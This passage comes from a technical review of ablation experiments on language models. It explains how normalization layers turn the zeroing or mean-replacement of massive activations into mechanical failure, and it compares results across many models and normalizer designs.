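In the intact 7B model, RMSNorm divides an ordinary coordinate of 0.2 at the first position by 46, which gives about 0.004. If all the coordinates except the two massive ones have an RMS of 0.5, then zeroing those two reduces the divisor to about 0.5, and the same coordinate comes out as 0.4. Its output grows by a factor of about 90, even though the coordinate itself was not changed.

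The value of 0.5 is only illustrative. The fifth-largest value in the LLaMA2-7B example was 157, and if it belongs to the first token's vector, it alone gives the remainder an RMS of 2.45. The coordinate of 0.2 would then normalize to about 0.08, still 19 times its normalized value before zeroing.

The leftover vector is not small in either case. An RMS of 0.5 is about 160 times √ε at ε = 10⁻⁵, and is a normal size for a token in the middle of a text. A researcher who checked only for unusually short vectors would find nothing wrong.

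The normalized vector is very unusual for the first position, however. The remainder is perpendicular to the removed part, so with a remainder of 0.5 the normalized vector turns by more than 89 degrees. In the intact model, each normalizer from layer 3 until the late cancelling block receives practically the same direction at this position in every text. After the edit, it receives a full-sized vector that points elsewhere and depends on the first word.

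The damage then spreads to positions that nobody edited, because the first token's key no longer matches the queries it used to match. Suppose its logit falls from 1 to −5, the same as the hundred other tokens in the earlier example. Those tokens then get 99% of the attention instead of 20%, so their contribution to the head's output grows fivefold. A head that used to write very little now adds an average of a hundred value vectors to the stream. This can happen at every later position, in every head that relied on the sink, for most of the network's depth.

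### What the mean replacement rules out

The means came from other texts, so they carry no information about the text being tested. Since the models work just as well with them, later layers don't need any information about the input from the activations' exact values. Zeroing therefore causes failure by disrupting the models' computation, not by removing information about the input.

In the 7B model, replacing the massive activations with their means still preserves a little information about the text. The means go wherever the massive activations were, including the first period or line break, and the location of that token varies with the text. In the 13B model, only the first token is involved, so the replacement doesn't preserve this information, yet the result is the same as in the 7B model.

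Zeroing the values lowers the normalizer's divisor, which enlarges all the other coordinates at that position. It also removes the two large numbers that produced the sink's constant key and value. Setting the values to their means reverses both changes, so the experiment can't distinguish damage from the wrong divisor from damage due to the missing constant key and value. Chen and colleagues raise the related objection that interventions on trained models often change a vector's size and direction together.

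An older result suggests that losing the constant may be enough. According to Sun, Chen and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found an abnormally large gain weight in a normalizer of LLaMA2-13B, and zeroing it severely damaged the model. The weight belongs to dimension 2100, one of the two dimensions that hold massive activations. The gain multiplies a coordinate after the division, so zeroing it removes the coordinate from the normalizer's output without changing the divisor. The evidence is only suggestive because the edit affects dimension 2100 at every token. If the normalizer comes before the block that creates the massive activations, the edit could also stop them from forming.

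The formulas also predict what would happen if an experiment zeroed the massive activations but kept the old divisor of 46. The normalized vector at the first position would be about 1% of its usual length. As with a zeroed embedding, the first token's key would give logits close to 0. If a hundred other tokens had logits of −5, the first token would still get 60% of the attention. Much of the sink would remain, although its value vector would be nearly zero. If the model recovered, the main cause of the original collapse would be the remaining activations, which are enlarged when the divisor shrinks.

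### Zeroing a creating or a cancelling block

Researchers more often zero a whole MLP than individual coordinates. If that MLP creates or cancels massive activations, we can roughly predict the effect from the life cycle of those activations, though the predictions here are untested.

Zeroing block 4 of Llama 2 7B should have about the same effect on the first token as zeroing that token's massive activations, because this block writes nearly all of their value. It would also remove whatever the block's MLP writes at every other token. If the model's performance collapsed, losing the massive activations could be the cause, so the collapse would not show that the MLP had computed anything about the text. Restoring the massive activations at their average values would show how much of the damage came from losing them.

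Two blocks produce the massive activations in Qwen2.5 7B, and zeroing one block's contribution might have surprisingly little effect because the normalizer removes most of the change in size. If both massive activations in the LLaMA2-7B example shrink to a tenth of their size, the vector's RMS falls from 46 to about 4.7. That is still more than nine times the RMS of the remaining entries, 0.5, and the normalized vector turns by only about 6 degrees. The output changes drastically only when the massive activations become comparable in size to the rest of the vector, so the damage shouldn't be proportional to the amount removed.

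Zeroing a block that cancels the massive activations would leave them in the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, they would reach the final normalizer, which would divide the first token's vector by about 46 and leave its other coordinates small. The logits at that position would then depend almost entirely on the two coordinates with massive activations, so the model would predict nearly the same distribution whatever the first token was.

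Only the few positions with massive activations would be affected this way. In a text of 4,096 tokens, adding 10 to the loss at two positions raises the average by only 0.005, so average perplexity is a poor way to detect this failure, while the loss at each position would reveal it. Other tokens would lose that block's ordinary write, and the attention sink would persist into the last layer, where it is normally absent.

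Shrinking massive activations without removing them could also leave large values of the opposite sign near the top of the network. A block that normally cancels these activations reads a normalized input, so it would still write nearly full-sized opposing values. If an edit had reduced activations of 2,557 and −1,507 to a tenth of their size, the block would leave roughly −2,300 and 1,360.

As noted in the previous section, Abbes and colleagues found a large rise in loss after bypassing the first layer of Qwen3-8B. The table of creating blocks shows that this model creates its massive activations in block 14, the MLP of layer 7, so the bypass didn't delete the block that writes them. It could still have prevented them by changing the direction of the first token's vector. Checking each dimension for massive activations after the bypass would show whether it did.

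### Eighteen models

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran their language-model interventions on only two models, both from the LLaMA2 family. Owen and colleagues extended the test to 18 models and found that the collapse is far from universal. One of them, OLMo-2-7B, has no massive activations by the usual definition. This table gives WikiText perplexities for some of the others, with a start-of-text token at the beginning of each input:

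| Model | Unmodified | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
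| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B have the worst results after zeroing. Gemma-7B's perplexity corresponds to a loss of about 56, while guessing uniformly over its vocabulary of 256,000 tokens would give a loss of ln V = 12.5. Mistral-7B's loss is 17, compared with 10.4 for uniform guessing. Both models therefore confidently favour wrong tokens, and their output hasn't faded towards zero. The Llama models' losses are lower than uniform guessing would give, so this comparison can't show whether they fail in the same way.

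Owen and colleagues looked for a property that predicts which models collapse, but found only a weak pattern. Models whose massive activations appear suddenly, stay constant and then vanish suddenly tend to degrade most, and LLaMA-2-7B is the standard example. In Falcon-2-11B, which hardly degrades, the massive activations rise in several steps through the middle layers. Gemma-7B is an exception, since it degrades more than any other model but doesn't follow the usual trajectory.

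Regrowth might explain part of this pattern. Owen and colleagues zeroed the values only once, where they first became massive. When a single block creates them, as in LLaMA-2-7B, no later layer restores them. But in models where many layers contribute, later layers may rebuild the values after the edit, so the model would lack a sink for only a few layers. Recording the same coordinates in the layers after the edit would test this explanation.

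Model family doesn't reliably predict the effect of zeroing massive activations. Gemma-3-4B does badly, while the smaller Gemma-3-1B and the larger Gemma-3-12B are nearly unaffected. The type of MLP doesn't determine the effect either, since Phi-4 barely changes even though it uses a gated MLP, as Llama does.

In most of these models, setting the values to their means did no measurable harm. The clearest exceptions are two Gemma 3 models run without a start-of-text token. In Gemma-3-12B, zeroing raised WikiText perplexity from 14.35 to 15.87, and the means raised it to 14.91, more than a third as much. In Gemma-3-4B, zeroing raised it from 8.47 to 267, and the means raised it to 9.00. Massive activations in these models also occur on ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold". Owen and colleagues grouped positions only into the first token and all later ones, so their means may have been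 too coarse. The values may also carry some information about the text, in which case losing it would explain part of the damage in these two models.

The Gemma models depend heavily on the start-of-text token. Without it, Gemma-7B has no massive activations and its perplexity is 3.1 × 10⁸ before any intervention, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of an ablation. In Gemma-2-9B, omitting the token also prevents massive activations and raises perplexity from 6.38 to 123, whereas keeping the token and zeroing the massive activations at the layer where they first appear raises it only to 7.09. Most of the damage from omitting the token in this model must therefore come from something other than losing these values at that layer.

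Massive activations also occur in vision models. When Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed the two largest in CLIP ViT-L, its image classification accuracy fell significantly. Setting them to their means instead had a negligible effect.

### Larger values, smaller writes

The studies of language models measure how well a model performs after the edit. In *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how the edit affects later writes at the same token. Their models generate video by starting with random noise and removing it step by step, and each token represents a small patch of a few frames.

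Massive activations in these models are largest in the tokens for the start of the video and the edges of the frame. The video encoder supplies relatively little content for these tokens. The start of the video, for example, carries about a quarter as much content as a typical later section. In language models, massive activations similarly tend to appear at first tokens and punctuation.

The rescaling follows from the normalizer's formula. Let A be the size of the massive activation and E the sum of the squares of all the other coordinates. RMSNorm then multiplies every other coordinate by

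1 / √(1 + A²/E)

relative to what it would be with A = 0. LayerNorm gives nearly the same factor, with E measured around the mean. As A grows, the coordinates that carry the content shrink.

Wan2.1-1.3B uses LayerNorm and has one massive dimension. Cheng and colleagues changed that dimension in block 9, at the tokens where it tends to be largest, and measured the writes in block 10 over 100 pairs of videos. Setting it to zero raised the writes at those tokens to between 1.3 and 1.5 times their normal size. Setting it to 2.5 times its largest value in the video reduced the attention and MLP writes to 0.50 and 0.52 times normal.

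Zeroing and enlargement had a weaker effect on other tokens, through attention. In the interior of the frames, attention writes rose to 1.07 times normal after zeroing and fell to 0.89 times normal after the enlargement. MLP writes there hardly changed, as expected, because the MLP processes each position separately.

This is direct evidence that massive activations regulate how much later layers write at a token. The regulation works in both directions and increases with the size of the change, which fits the formula. The evidence doesn't fully isolate the divisor's effect, because the massive coordinate is also part of the next block's input.

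The values are also much smaller than those in LLaMA2-7B. A typical peak in Wan2.1-1.3B is about 45 in 1,536 dimensions. That peak alone gives an RMS of 1.2, compared with an RMS of 46 for LLaMA2-7B's first token, so zeroing it enlarges the other coordinates much less after normalization. Zeroing made the videos somewhat worse, but the model didn't collapse. Enlarging the values in the early denoising steps slightly improved an overall quality score, from 81.39 to 81.76 out of 100.

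### Why the values are so large

The forward pass doesn't explain why LLaMA2-7B needs a value of 2,557 when a tenth of that would give nearly the same normalized vector. Chen and colleagues looked for the answer in training, where gradients pass backward through the same attention weights. For one head, the gradient at the value vector of position s is

∇v_s = Σₜ aₜₛ gₜ

where aₜₛ is the attention that position t pays to s, and gₜ is the gradient of the head's output at t. An attention sink receives attention from nearly all later positions, so it also collects gradients from nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues call this a gradient sink. In the models they examined, the gradient at the first token's normalized attention input was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

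The gradient then passes back through RMSNorm, which shrinks it by a factor of at least 46 because the RMS is 46 and the largest gain is 1. In the reported measurements, the tokens with the largest activations had the strongest gradient amplification inside the attention layer and the strongest weakening at the normalizer. These effects nearly cancelled, so the residual stream gradient usually changed little across the attention layer. On this account, massive activations develop during training because they limit the sink's gradient.

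If that is right, weakening the gradient by other means should make massive activations smaller. Chen and colleagues trained models with a modification that they call V-scale, which replaces each value vector v with

v · ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

where C is a learned positive number for each head. This greatly weakens the gradient for short value vectors, such as those at a sink, and leaves long ones almost alone. In a model with 300 million parameters, the median ratio of the first token's gradient to that of its neighbours fell from about 40 to 5.6. The attention sinks remained, and the massive activations became much smaller.

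V-scale also shortens the value vectors in the forward pass, which could itself have shrunk the massive activations. Chen and colleagues therefore trained another model in which the forward pass used the original values and only the gradients followed the V-scale formula. Massive activations shrank by a similar amount, so changing the gradients is enough to suppress them. The experiments cover Llama-like models of up to a billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues don't rule out other influences, such as the optimizer or the training data.

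This account explains the size of the values but not the collapse after zeroing. Inference computes no gradients, so removing activations that regulated gradients during training can't in itself cause the collapse. It has to come from the forward pass, through the changed divisor, the missing constant or both.

The account fits the arithmetic of the forward pass. Reducing the massive activations to a tenth of their size barely changes the normalized vector's direction but lets roughly ten times as much gradient through, so their exact size matters much more during training than afterwards.

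Chen and colleagues' one-billion-parameter V-scale model did about as well on standard tests as the same model without the modification, which suggests that not all language models need massive activations. LLaMA2-7B fails without them because its later layers were trained with them present.

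## Models trained or fine-tuned with different normalization

If normalizers make models fragile to zeroing activations, a model with a different normalizer should be fragile in a different way. Researchers have trained models with other normalizers, switched off normalizers in trained models, and fine-tuned GPT-2 to work without any. Most of these experiments measured activation size or prediction quality, and few measured the effect of zeroing.

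### Four ways to normalize a 7B model

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and varied the normalization. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are:

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Pre-norm plus post-sublayer norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
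| Post-sublayer norm plus query-key norm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The third model normalizes only the queries and keys instead of each sublayer's whole input. DynamicTanh replaces the normalizers with a fixed-shape function.

All four models predict text about equally well and all have attention sinks, so a model doesn't need activations in the thousands for either. The normalizer also affects the size of the largest activation more than the training settings do. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues kept pre-norm and varied the learning rate, weight decay, optimizer and amount of data, the largest activation ranged from 1,447 to 12,275.

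Query-key normalization alone probably doesn't explain the 92. Qwen3 8B also uses it and has massive activations, but it normalizes each sublayer's input as well. OLMo 2 has the same arrangement as the third model, and Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B.

These runs didn't include any zeroing, but we can estimate its effect from the normalization formula. A single activation of 3,818 gives a 4,096-dimensional vector an RMS of about 60. If the other coordinates have an RMS of 0.5, zeroing the large activation makes their normalized values about 120 times larger. With an activation of 520, the factor is about 16.

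### DynamicTanh at zero

DynamicTanh computes tanh(αx) separately for each coordinate x, with a learned number α, and then applies a gain and bias. For small x, tanh(αx) is approximately αx, so it passes smoothly through zero with slope α. DynamicTanh needs no ε because it doesn't divide by anything.

If α is 1, a remainder with an RMS of 0.01 stays at 0.01, whereas RMSNorm with ε = 10⁻⁵ raises it to 0.95. Zeroing one coordinate also can't affect the others, so a coordinate of 0.2 comes out as 0.197 whether its neighbour is 0 or 2,557.

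DynamicTanh prevents the enlargement but makes fading more likely, so a model that uses it can still fail mechanically. If an ablation leaves a stream at a tenth of its usual size, attention also receives a vector that is much too small. If this happens at every position and the layer has no biases, the attention logits fall to about a hundredth of their usual size and attention becomes nearly uniform.

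Tanh levels off at 1 for large inputs, so an activation of 2,557 has practically the same effect as one of 5. In 4,096 dimensions, RMSNorm can return up to 64 for a single coordinate while pushing the others towards zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest that this is why DynamicTanh models don't develop massive activations.

Owen and colleagues got a similar result with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. DynamicTanh lowered its largest activation from 1,416 to 47, and average accuracy on standard tests fell from 50.3% to 49.9%. Both their model and the 7B model still had attention sinks, which became weaker in theirs and more common in the 7B model.

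### Small outputs under a post-sublayer norm

Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalize both the input and the output of each sublayer F:

h ← h + Norm(F(Norm(h)))

*Peri-LN* (2025) argues that this limits the stream's growth because each write adds a nearly constant amount of variance. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* proves that the average size of the stream's coordinates then grows at most linearly with depth. Its corresponding bound for pre-norm with weight decay grows exponentially with depth.

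The outer normalizer treats small vectors just as the inner one does. If it is an RMSNorm, an output of exact zeros stays zero. But with ε = 10⁻⁶, it rescales an attention output with an RMS of 0.01 to an RMS of 0.995, practically the same as it would an output with an RMS of 10. It then multiplies both by the same gain.

A post-sublayer norm makes it harder for a layer to write almost nothing to the residual stream. In a pre-norm model, a head can do this by attending to a sink token with a short value vector. With a post-sublayer norm, attending to the sink only reduces that head's share of the layer's write. If every head in the layer attends to a sink at once, the norm scales their combined output up to the usual size, unless the output's scale is below √ε.

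The same thing happens when a researcher silences heads. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) writes out the attention layer of Gemma 2, in which the RMS of the layer's combined output divides every head's contribution. Suppose a layer has 16 heads whose outputs are equally long and perpendicular to one another:

| Heads left | Length of the layer's write, pre-norm | Length with post-sublayer norm | Each surviving head's contribution with post-sublayer norm |
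|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1 | normal |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 times normal |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 times normal |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

Silencing attention heads in a pre-norm model shrinks the layer's write. With a post-sublayer norm, the write keeps its full length until the last head is silenced, then drops to zero. Damage from silencing 15 of the 16 heads could therefore come from their absence or from the norm scaling the remaining head's write to four times its normal strength. Zeroing the layer's write after the post-sublayer norm avoids this problem, but it removes all 16 heads.

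Overlooking this normalizer gives wrong results even without an ablation. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) splits the attention writes of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct into contributions from individual heads. These contributions added up to 3.05 times the correct total when the calculation left out the post-sublayer norm, and 0.9999 times when it was included.

Some newer architectures normalize each head's output separately. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) analyses two of them, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, and splits a head's output into a part b along a fixed sink direction and a remainder r that carries the content. When b is much longer than r, the normalizer scales the content by about 1/‖b‖. If b is ten times as long as r, deleting b makes the normalized content about ten times larger. Massive activations involve the same mechanism, but here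 it acts within a single head.

### Zeroing massive activations in Gemma and OLMo

The closest thing to a direct test is the zeroing experiment by Owen and colleagues, because it covers Gemma and OLMo models from before and after the switch to post-sublayer norms. Their perplexities imply these increases in loss on WikiText:

| Model | Post-sublayer norm | Increase in loss after zeroing |
|---|---|---|
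| Gemma-7B | no | 54.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | yes | 2.54 |
| Gemma-2-9B | yes | 0.11 |
| Gemma-3-1B | yes | 0.04 |
| Gemma-3-4B | yes | 3.22 |
| Gemma-3-12B | yes | 0.005 |
| OLMo-7B | no | 7.69 |
| OLMo-2-7B | yes | no massive activations to zero |

Every model with a post-sublayer norm did much better than its pre-norm predecessor. The normalization could explain this, but so could differences in training data and other design choices between the generations. Two of the newer models still degraded badly, while GPT-2 and OPT-6.7B, which use only pre-norm, barely changed. A post-sublayer norm is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to keep working after this edit.

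Output normalization also doesn't reliably prevent massive activations. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds them in Gemma 3 and reports that they get larger with model size. Some exceed the range of float16, which ends at about 65,500. Owen and colleagues cite an investigation that traced this overflow to very large values from the output normalizer. The normalizer can produce such values because it fixes a write's size only before the gain is applied, and training can make the gain large.

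Owen and colleagues also noticed that the largest activations in Gemma-2-2B and several Gemma 3 models keep rising from layer to layer. Later layers may therefore rebuild the values after they are zeroed once. This rebuilding can't fully explain why some of these models degrade so little, since Gemma-3-4B shows the same rise and degrades badly.

An edit that adds too much to the residual stream can also disrupt a pre-norm model. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) studies a method that feeds a model's later representations back into its residual stream. The method had brought no clear gain on Qwen models, which the paper attributes partly to a "norm shock" in Qwen3, a pre-norm model. The added vector changes the stream's norm, while later layers still write vectors suited to the original norm. This mismatch changes the stream's direction, as it does after an ablation.

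### Small queries and keys

Query-key normalization applies a normalizer to each head's queries and keys before taking their dot products. *QUEST* (2026) explains that without this step, a longer query makes attention sharper, and a longer key draws more attention to its token from queries that point in a similar direction.

Normalizing the stream doesn't fix these lengths. A query can be short because the normalized stream has little in the directions that the query matrix picks up, and an ablation can cause this. Suppose a query has an RMS of 1, nearly all of it from one earlier write, and the remainder has an RMS of 0.05. After the write is ablated, the remainder gives one token a logit of 0.4 and each of a hundred others a logit of 0. That token gets 1.5% of the attention, so the head attends to all the tokens almost equally.

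Query-key normalization makes the remainder 20 times larger. If the keys stay the same, this raises the token's logit to 8, so the head gives 97% of its attention to a token that hardly mattered before. An exactly zero query stays zero under RMSNorm and gives uniform attention in both designs.

The enlargement is limited. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) notes that a normalized query is roughly as long as its gain vector. For a head with 128 dimensions and gains of 1, no logit can exceed about 11.3, which is still enough to put nearly all the attention on one token. QUEST's own design normalizes only the keys, so a query that loses most of its length still gives nearly uniform attention.

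Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, tested whether models use the lengths of keys. In models with 190 million parameters, they swapped key lengths between texts at the same position and kept the directions fixed. The loss rose by 0.188 with standard attention but by only 0.00012 with query-key normalization, where all keys already have nearly the same length. An edit that changes only key lengths can therefore damage a standard model but barely affect one with query-key normalization. The test did not cover edits that change key directions, which query-key normalization can make more harmful.

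### Switching norms off in trained Gemma 3 models

Gahtan and colleagues took trained Gemma 3 models and, without retraining them, replaced the post-sublayer norms, the query-key norms, or both with the identity function.

They measured the effect with a quantity they call effective depth, which summarizes how much the residual stream's representation of a set of texts changes between layers. It is 1 if every layer represents the similarities between the texts in the same way. If the writes were equally large and unrelated to one another, it would be just under 2. These values follow from their results:

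| Model | Unmodified | Post-sublayer norms off | Query-key norms off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.90 | 1.01 | 3.11 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.29 | 1.03 | 2.88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.13 | 1.03 | 3.26 |

Without post-sublayer norms, the effective depth falls almost to its minimum. This may be because some early sublayers produce very large raw outputs, which then dominate the stream at every later layer, or because most raw outputs are too small to change the stream much. Recording the size of each raw output would distinguish between the two explanations. Switching off the query-key norms raises the effective depth, and in the 4B and 12B models the increase comes largely from the first position.

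Switching off a post-sublayer norm deletes no information about the text, because the raw output has the same content as the normalized one and keeps its original size. The collapse must therefore be mechanical. But Gahtan and colleagues measured the stream's geometry, not the loss, so the result doesn't show how much worse the models' predictions became.

When a model is trained without these norms from the start, its weights can adapt to their absence. Gahtan and colleagues tested this by briefly training Gemma-style models with 270 million parameters. The loss was 5.06 with all the norms, 5.08 without post-sublayer norms and 5.09 without either kind, and the effective depth hardly changed. But in the models without post-sublayer norms, the first position's vector grew to 5.5 times the usual length, compared with 1.5 times in the models that had them.

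A loss of 5 means these models had learned little, so we can't infer from them what happens after full training. The 7B runs by Sun, Canziani and colleagues are better evidence. In those runs, leaving out the post-sublayer norm raised perplexity only from 9.8 to 10.1. So a model can learn to work without these norms, even though switching them off in a trained model drastically changes its residual stream.

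### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the normalizers from trained GPT-2 models and fine-tuned the models to adapt. They replaced LayerNorm's scale S, which differs for every vector, with a constant equal to the average scale at the time of removal. They kept the mean subtraction, gain and bias, so the remaining operation was linear.

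Replacing all the normalizers at once broke the models beyond repair, so Baroni and colleagues replaced them one at a time and fine-tuned in between. They started with the normalizers before the MLPs, then replaced those before attention, and finally the last one. They also added a term to the training loss to encourage vectors at different positions to have similar spreads.

The loss ended up only slightly higher than in models that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. On held-out text from the fine-tuning dataset, the difference was 0.07 for GPT-2 small, 0.03 for medium, 0.01 for large and 0.03 for XL. Further fine-tuning didn't close the gap.

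The fine-tuned GPT-2 XL had one serious failure, on The Pile, where its average loss was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original model. The median loss was about the same, and a few sequences caused the whole difference. When Baroni and colleagues left out sequences with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data, such as certain control characters, the average fell to 2.40. The loss was probably so high because such tokens produce vectors of unusual length. LayerNorm would have rescaled these vectors, but dividing by a fixed number leaves their unusual length to affect the logits.

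The first position's vector also stopped growing unusually long. In GPT-2 medium, its length normally jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. In the version without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500, similar to other positions. Attention sinks became less common but didn't disappear. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55% to 45%.

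Some neurons stopped affecting the loss once LayerNorm was removed. Entropy neurons, in the last MLP, write long vectors that change all the logits by nearly the same amount. That alone hardly affects the probabilities, but the vectors also raise the final normalizer's scale, which shrinks every logit and makes the model less confident. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 medium with their means. The loss rose in the original model but didn't change in the version without LayerNorm, where the scale is fixed. The neurons already had less effect in the model fine-tuned with LayerNorm, so fine-tuning itself accounts for part of the change.

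Entropy neurons are therefore useful mainly for their effect on the scale. The version without LayerNorm is also overconfident, and the loss of these neurons may be one reason.

Removing LayerNorm made estimates of a head's direct effect on a logit exact. Researchers usually estimate this effect with the normalization scale recorded on the unmodified run. Baroni and colleagues compared this estimate with the actual change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output just before the final normalizer. In GPT-2 small, the average error was 49% of the average size of the actual change. Without LayerNorm, the error was zero because the scale no longer depends on the head. The 49% is for single logits, and errors in the difference between two logits should usually be smaller.

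However, when Baroni and colleagues used gradients to predict the effect of copying part of the stream from one prompt to another, the predictions were about as inaccurate without LayerNorm as with it. Most of the error in that experiment must therefore come from other nonlinear parts of the model. Copying between similar prompts is a milder edit than zeroing a large write, so the result doesn't show that gradients would predict the effect of zeroing any better.

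These models show that GPT-2 can predict text without rescaling each vector, but only after its weights have adapted. The original GPT-2 broke when all its normalizers were removed at once, so these models don't show that the normalizers are unimportant there. They also can't directly explain a failure in the original, because fine-tuning changed the first position, the sinks and the entropy neurons as well as the normalizers.

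Researchers could still use these models for comparison by zeroing the same head in the version without LayerNorm and in the one fine-tuned with it. If the damage is similar, rescaling is probably not the main cause. If only the model with LayerNorm fails, rescaling is a likely cause, although the difference in the two models' weights could also explain the result.

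## Controls that separate mechanical failure from lost content

Each control changes one feature of a zeroing experiment, such as the replacement vector or the number the normalizer divides by. If the model then works again, that feature probably caused most of the damage. If it still fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the control may have broken the model in a new way.

### The case for and against zero

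Zero is the simplest replacement for a component's output. It needs no dataset, so two researchers who zero the same head run the same experiment. In a pre-norm model, zeroing a component is also equivalent to deleting it, as *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* points out, whereas using the mean is equivalent to replacing the component with a fixed bias vector. Zeroing is therefore the appropriate test of whether a smaller model would work without a head.

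The main objection to zero ablation is that zero is an arbitrary value, and setting an activation to zero also removes any constant vector that later layers learned to rely on.

Miller and colleagues give an example from Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformer weights, so researchers know the exact algorithm. One of these models computes the fraction of characters so far that are x's. Its attention head uses its direct connection to the input only for the position encodings, which are the same for every text. Resampling the connection replaces the encodings with identical ones and does no harm. Zeroing it removes the encodings, and the model fails even though no information about the particular text has been lost.

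Three automatic circuit-finding methods had seemed to miss this connection. All three used or approximated resampling, and when Miller and colleagues scored them against the circuit needed under resampling, each recovered that circuit perfectly.

Miller and colleagues don't conclude that zero ablation is always wrong. If the task is to name the right one of two people, mean ablation tests only how the model picks between the names, while zero ablation also tests whatever makes the model produce a name at all. But zero ablation is a problem for studying normalization because it mixes three possible causes of failure: lost content, a missing constant and a changed scale.

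### Zero and mean compared

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tried both replacements on seven models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they picked the 1% of residual stream coordinates, across all layers, that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They ablated these and measured how much less often the model preferred the grammatical sentence. The damage from zeros and the damage from means correlated as follows:

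| Models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Falcon3-3B, Phi-4-mini, DeepSeek-7B, Mistral-7B | 0.988 to 0.999 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.766 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.541 |

In the five models at the top, the means were only about 0.0001 or 0.00001, so zero and mean ablation inserted nearly the same values. Their near-perfect agreement is therefore no evidence that zero is a safe choice. In GPT-2 XL, the means often differed clearly from zero, and the choice between the two ablations mattered.

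The method description also suggests that the mean was a single average over all coordinates and layers. If so, positive and negative coordinates cancel, and the test differs from ordinary mean ablation, which gives each coordinate its own mean.

Mean ablation lowered accuracy at least as much as zero ablation in this study. Ablating a random 1% of coordinates lowered accuracy by 1.68 points with zeros and 5.82 with means, while ablating the selected coordinates lowered it by 7.61 and 7.88 points. The gap between selected and random coordinates was therefore 5.9 points under zero ablation but only 2.1 under mean ablation.

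Across five models and six tasks, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* reports that accuracy losses under the two replacements correlated at 0.97 for whole attention heads and MLPs in the main setting, and at 0.90 or more in the others. For sets of individual MLP neurons in the main setting, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the researchers chose the neurons. The means came from altered versions of the same task's prompts, so they weren't close to zero by construction.

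But a high correlation shows only that the two replacements rank ablations similarly. It would be just as high if zeros did twice as much damage in every case. Some of the agreement may also arise because accuracy can't fall below zero, and removing many MLPs at once may bring it close to zero with either replacement.

The GPT-2 small study that needed more components under zero ablation found a large difference between zero and mean ablation. It ablated each component in turn, from the last layer to the first, and permanently removed it if the output distribution changed by less than a threshold. On a three-letter acronym completion task, the procedure could remove only about 20% of the non-embedding parameters with zero ablation before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, it removed 33% and kept 100% accuracy, leaving all the MLPs but only 2 of the 144 attention heads.

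Replacing a head's output with its mean also removes information about the individual acronym, so lost content can't explain why zero ablation did worse than mean ablation. The loss of the constant part of the heads' outputs could explain it. A change in the normalization scale could too, because deleting 142 heads can reduce the residual stream's norm far more than deleting one, but the study didn't record the scale. The clearest disagreements between the two methods come from GPT-2 models, so close agreement in newer models is a poor reason to ignore the choice between them when working on GPT-2.

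### When the mean is itself too short

Mean replacement has a limit that follows from how vectors average. Split a component's write into a part c that is the same for every input and a part v that varies. If the varying parts have equal lengths and unrelated directions, the average over N inputs has a squared length of about

‖c‖² + ‖v‖² / N

If a component's writes have no constant part, their average over N inputs is shorter than a typical write by a factor of √N, so with many inputs mean ablation is almost the same edit as zero ablation. A model that fails under both may therefore have failed for mechanical reasons both times.

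The same thing can happen to the whole stream. Suppose the vectors at a position have RMS 1 and are unrelated from text to text. Their average over 10,000 texts has an RMS of 0.01, and a normalizer with ε = 10⁻⁵ scales this random remainder back up to 95% of full size. Over 100,000 texts, the RMS falls to 0.0032, about √ε, and the output drops to 71%. A stream with a sizeable constant part won't average to a vector this short, so it is worth computing the length of the mean before using it.

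The formula may also help explain why the size of the dataset matters. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for the two-names task by mean-ablating everything outside it, with about seven prompts per sentence template in each mean. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit preserved more of the model's performance as the dataset grew. Averaging seven prompts leaves a random residue about 38% as long as v, while averaging a hundred reduces it to 10%.

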